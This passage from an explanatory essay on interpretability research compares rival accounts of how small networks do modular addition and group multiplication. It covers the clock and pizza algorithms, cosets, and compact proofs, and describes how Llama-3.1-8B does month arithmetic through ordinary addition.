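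Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. Some seemed to use both methods at once, on different circles.

Many of the networks didn't use circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some that failed, the numbers lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites their paper as one of seven showing that circular structure is a "robust empirical regularity" of modular addition. Anyone who took a base rate from such citations would overestimate how often circles occur.

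### One algorithm or two?

In May 2025, the two methods began to look like versions of the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compared the networks' algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

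A clock with 59 hours can't be split up like this, because 59 is prime, but a network can do something similar. On the circle where each step covers 17 places, 0 and 7 are neighbours, because 7 steps cover 119 places, which is two full turns plus one place. A neuron that is most active for 0 is almost as active for 7 and 52, and a little less active for 14 and 45, so these numbers form a loose group. The groups are different on each circle, and only the correct answer belongs to the right group on every circle. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

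They presented the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this one algorithm, so both earlier accounts could be right at a finer level of detail. But a description general enough to cover both can't show which one a particular network uses.

Later the same year, many of the same researchers took a stronger position. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that both kinds of network use the pizza's geometry, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They considered all the neurons for one circle together. Each neuron in the first MLP layer mostly receives one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b:

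$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R)$$

If every neuron has the same shift for both numbers (φ_L = φ_R), the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. That sum is twice the midpoint, and its possible values fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither shape is the thin circle that the clock method needs.

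Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one circle in each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a clock network and a pizza network. In both, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation and showed the same disc. In hundreds of other networks, neurons were usually most active when a and b were close together, whichever kind of attention the network had. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, formed the torus instead.

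They give strong evidence that ordinary attention produces something much closer to a pizza than its discoverers thought, but weaker evidence that the clock plays no part. Their mathematical argument applies only to neurons with the form above, and they report in an appendix that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carry a wave in a + b, which is exactly what a clock computes. They also conclude there that the two kinds of network are very close under all metrics, but in their table they describe the difference in gradient symmetry as "very strong".

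Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used their distance measure in November 2026 and found values of 0.976 to 0.990 in all its networks, well above 0.6, the cutoff below which a network counts as a pizza. These values don't show that the networks use the clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that torus networks score high on the measure too.

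The clock helped researchers know what to look for, since circles and waves appear in many of these networks. But it was a poor guide to how the network combines the two numbers, because circular embeddings fit the clock and the pizza equally well. Researchers changed their minds when they measured something on which the two methods differ, and again when they stopped studying neurons one at a time. *Assign and Add* (2026) checks its own network against the known circuit for modular addition, a kind of check that is more informative when it includes rival circuits.

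The clock circuit has also helped researchers find structure that others had missed. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock to this task through logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With 7 as the modulus, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 4 (the fourth), one adds the exponents 2 and 4 to get 6. That is a full turn of a six-hour clock, so the answer is the zeroth power, 1. A network can therefore multiply on a clock if it arranges the numbers in this order, but the pattern is hard to see when researchers list them in numerical order.

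### From rotations to shuffles

Chughtai and colleagues extended the angle account from clocks to any finite group, which is a finite set of operations that one can combine and undo. Their main example was the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines their shuffles. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The correct answer has the largest total. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the angle method is a special case of this method.

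They supported the account with evidence "mostly mirroring" that of Nanda and colleagues. The theory predicts the patterns that a network's 120 output scores should follow, and two of those patterns explained 84.8% of the variance. Keeping only those two cut the network's error on new examples by 70%. Performance fell when they removed the components that should matter under the theory, but not when they removed those that should be noise.

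Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons track where individual cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in slot 5 to slot j, and the second takes the card in slot k to slot 1. Together they move the card from slot 5 to slot 1 only if j = k. One neuron could check this with the following values:

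| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the first shuffle, for slot j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value from the second shuffle, for slot k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds the two values, and they cancel exactly when the slots match. If j is 4 and k is 2, the total is 4 and the neuron is active, which shows that the card from slot 5 did not end up in slot 1. If j is 2 and k is 4, the total is −4 and the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checks like this for all 25 pairs of slots can identify the shuffle. The sets of shuffles that a neuron responds to in the same way are called cosets. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup, a smaller group of shuffles inside the full one.

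Two teams had now given full but incompatible explanations of the same kind of network. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident in the results, even in such a simple setting.

### Tests that a rival would also pass

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and all the results were consistent with it. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated those interventions on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the networks can't use the coset method. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

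| Change to the network | Shuffling five cards | Adding with 53 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results go in the same direction whether or not the coset account can be true, so they are very weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues could also explain the last row without cosets. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half its input's absolute value. In their account of the network, the half-input terms cancel out across neurons, so replacing ReLUs with absolute values only doubles the remaining activations, which makes the network more confident.

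They found structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. The matrices for a group also move points around in space, and for some small sets of points, every shuffle merely rearranges the set. One such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron for four cards, or five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for five cards. The networks had learned these sets. In a complete circuit, each ordered pair of points has at least one neuron of its own, so five points need at least 25 neurons. Each neuron lowers a candidate's score to the extent that the candidate matches one point of the neuron's pair with the other. The correct answer matches every point with itself, and the neurons that pair a point with itself never activate, so the correct answer avoids the largest penalties.

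Both earlier teams were right about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron that fits both descriptions must have the new structure. But neither earlier account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had carried over the matrices from the clock account without explaining how the network multiplies them. The tasks differ at that step, because adding on a clock allows a shortcut that shuffling cards does not.

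Wu and colleagues also used an analogy with a published circuit for modular addition to guess one relation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and so knew what to measure. The measurement could have proved the guess wrong, but the relation left little of the variation unexplained.

The new account also explained a puzzling earlier result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one four-dimensional representation of shuffles much more often than another. The smallest set of points has five members for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations, networks more often learned those with smaller sets.

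This is some of the most direct evidence that training favours smaller mechanisms, because it counts how often different mechanisms appear in networks that learned the same task. However, it comes from one architecture and one group, and a network usually combines several representations. The result also depends on how simplicity is measured, because the number of neurons predicted which representation networks would learn but the number of dimensions did not.

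### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a compact proof, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Researchers can try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles of five cards (120 × 120), so they can compare the accuracy a proof guarantees with the true accuracy.

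The proof first calculates how far the correct answer leads the runner-up in an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Under the new account, this lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough. The proof then uses the weights to calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 10 points and the differences could reduce it by at most 8, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof shows that the network must be right.

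The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. But a false explanation makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one, which increases the possible differences between them and lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The new account gave an average minimum of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, about a third of the time needed to try every input. In theory, its speed advantage grows with the size of the group.

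The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proof failed lacked part of the predicted structure. Some also made larger errors and had larger weights, possibly because training had got stuck at a worse solution. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they worked out which departures to look for by studying the networks where the proof had failed.

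The 0% for cosets doesn't show that the coset account is false either. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh.

Compact proofs favor simple explanations, because a proof can be faster than trying every input only if the explanation compresses the network. But simplicity alone is not enough. The coset explanation was simple enough to give a fast proof, but that proof guaranteed nothing about the network's performance.

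### Months, hours and the number 14

The clock influenced how researchers explained arithmetic in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the trigonometric helix in 2025, the account that Lindsey and colleagues compared with lookup tables. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that models instead combine many rules of thumb. In their account, one neuron might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, and another when it has a certain remainder.

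Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary arithmetic to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?". It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle, and small networks add on circles, so one would have expected it to move six steps around a circle of twelve months.

The two accounts make different predictions about sums that give the same month. The sums 3 and 15 both give March, so a model that only rotated through twelve months would treat them alike. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from month questions into plain addition problems. Month questions with the same answer but different sums made the model write different numbers. Copying from "six months after August" tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because the month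 questions never involve hundreds. The model wrote the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those with an extra 100, and it never wrote a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into any month question, made the model answer February about as reliably as when it was asked directly.

They chose what to copy by training linear maps for IIA, a method that Sutter and colleagues showed can mislead. But they trained the maps separately for each task, so the training did not require a sum from one task to make sense in another. They also could not reliably detect the circle of months in the place where the model does the addition until layers 22 to 25, although the model had started to produce the answer by layer 18.

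Circles did play a part, but with periods that suit decimal arithmetic. The 28 neurons formed groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and none repeats every 12. For "four hours after 18:00", one group indicates that the sum is even, and another that it ends in 2. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the *other* neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%.

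Both sides of the earlier dispute could be partly right, because a researcher who studied these neurons one at a time could find a collection of rules, while one who studied the whole group could find trigonometry. One part of one neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and another part responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five, which looks like a rule of thumb. But each neuron whose response repeats every five numbers also pushes the model's state in some direction on the same circle, and together these pushes point to the correct remainder.

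The two descriptions still differ on whether the rules form a system. The rules seem to form one in this layer, since each group writes to its own circle and the groups don't interfere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in depth. They also probably missed some neurons that repeat over longer intervals, because most of the remaining errors involved large numbers.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the shared circuit as a reason to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the circuit still controls the output. The month questions show how much depends on that condition. Even when the numbers to add were no larger than twelve, the model answered only 82% of the questions correctly, and most errors occurred when the count passed December. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying its state into an addition problem still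 revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, such as 30, into a month. Feucht and colleagues have not yet explained how the model does this conversion.
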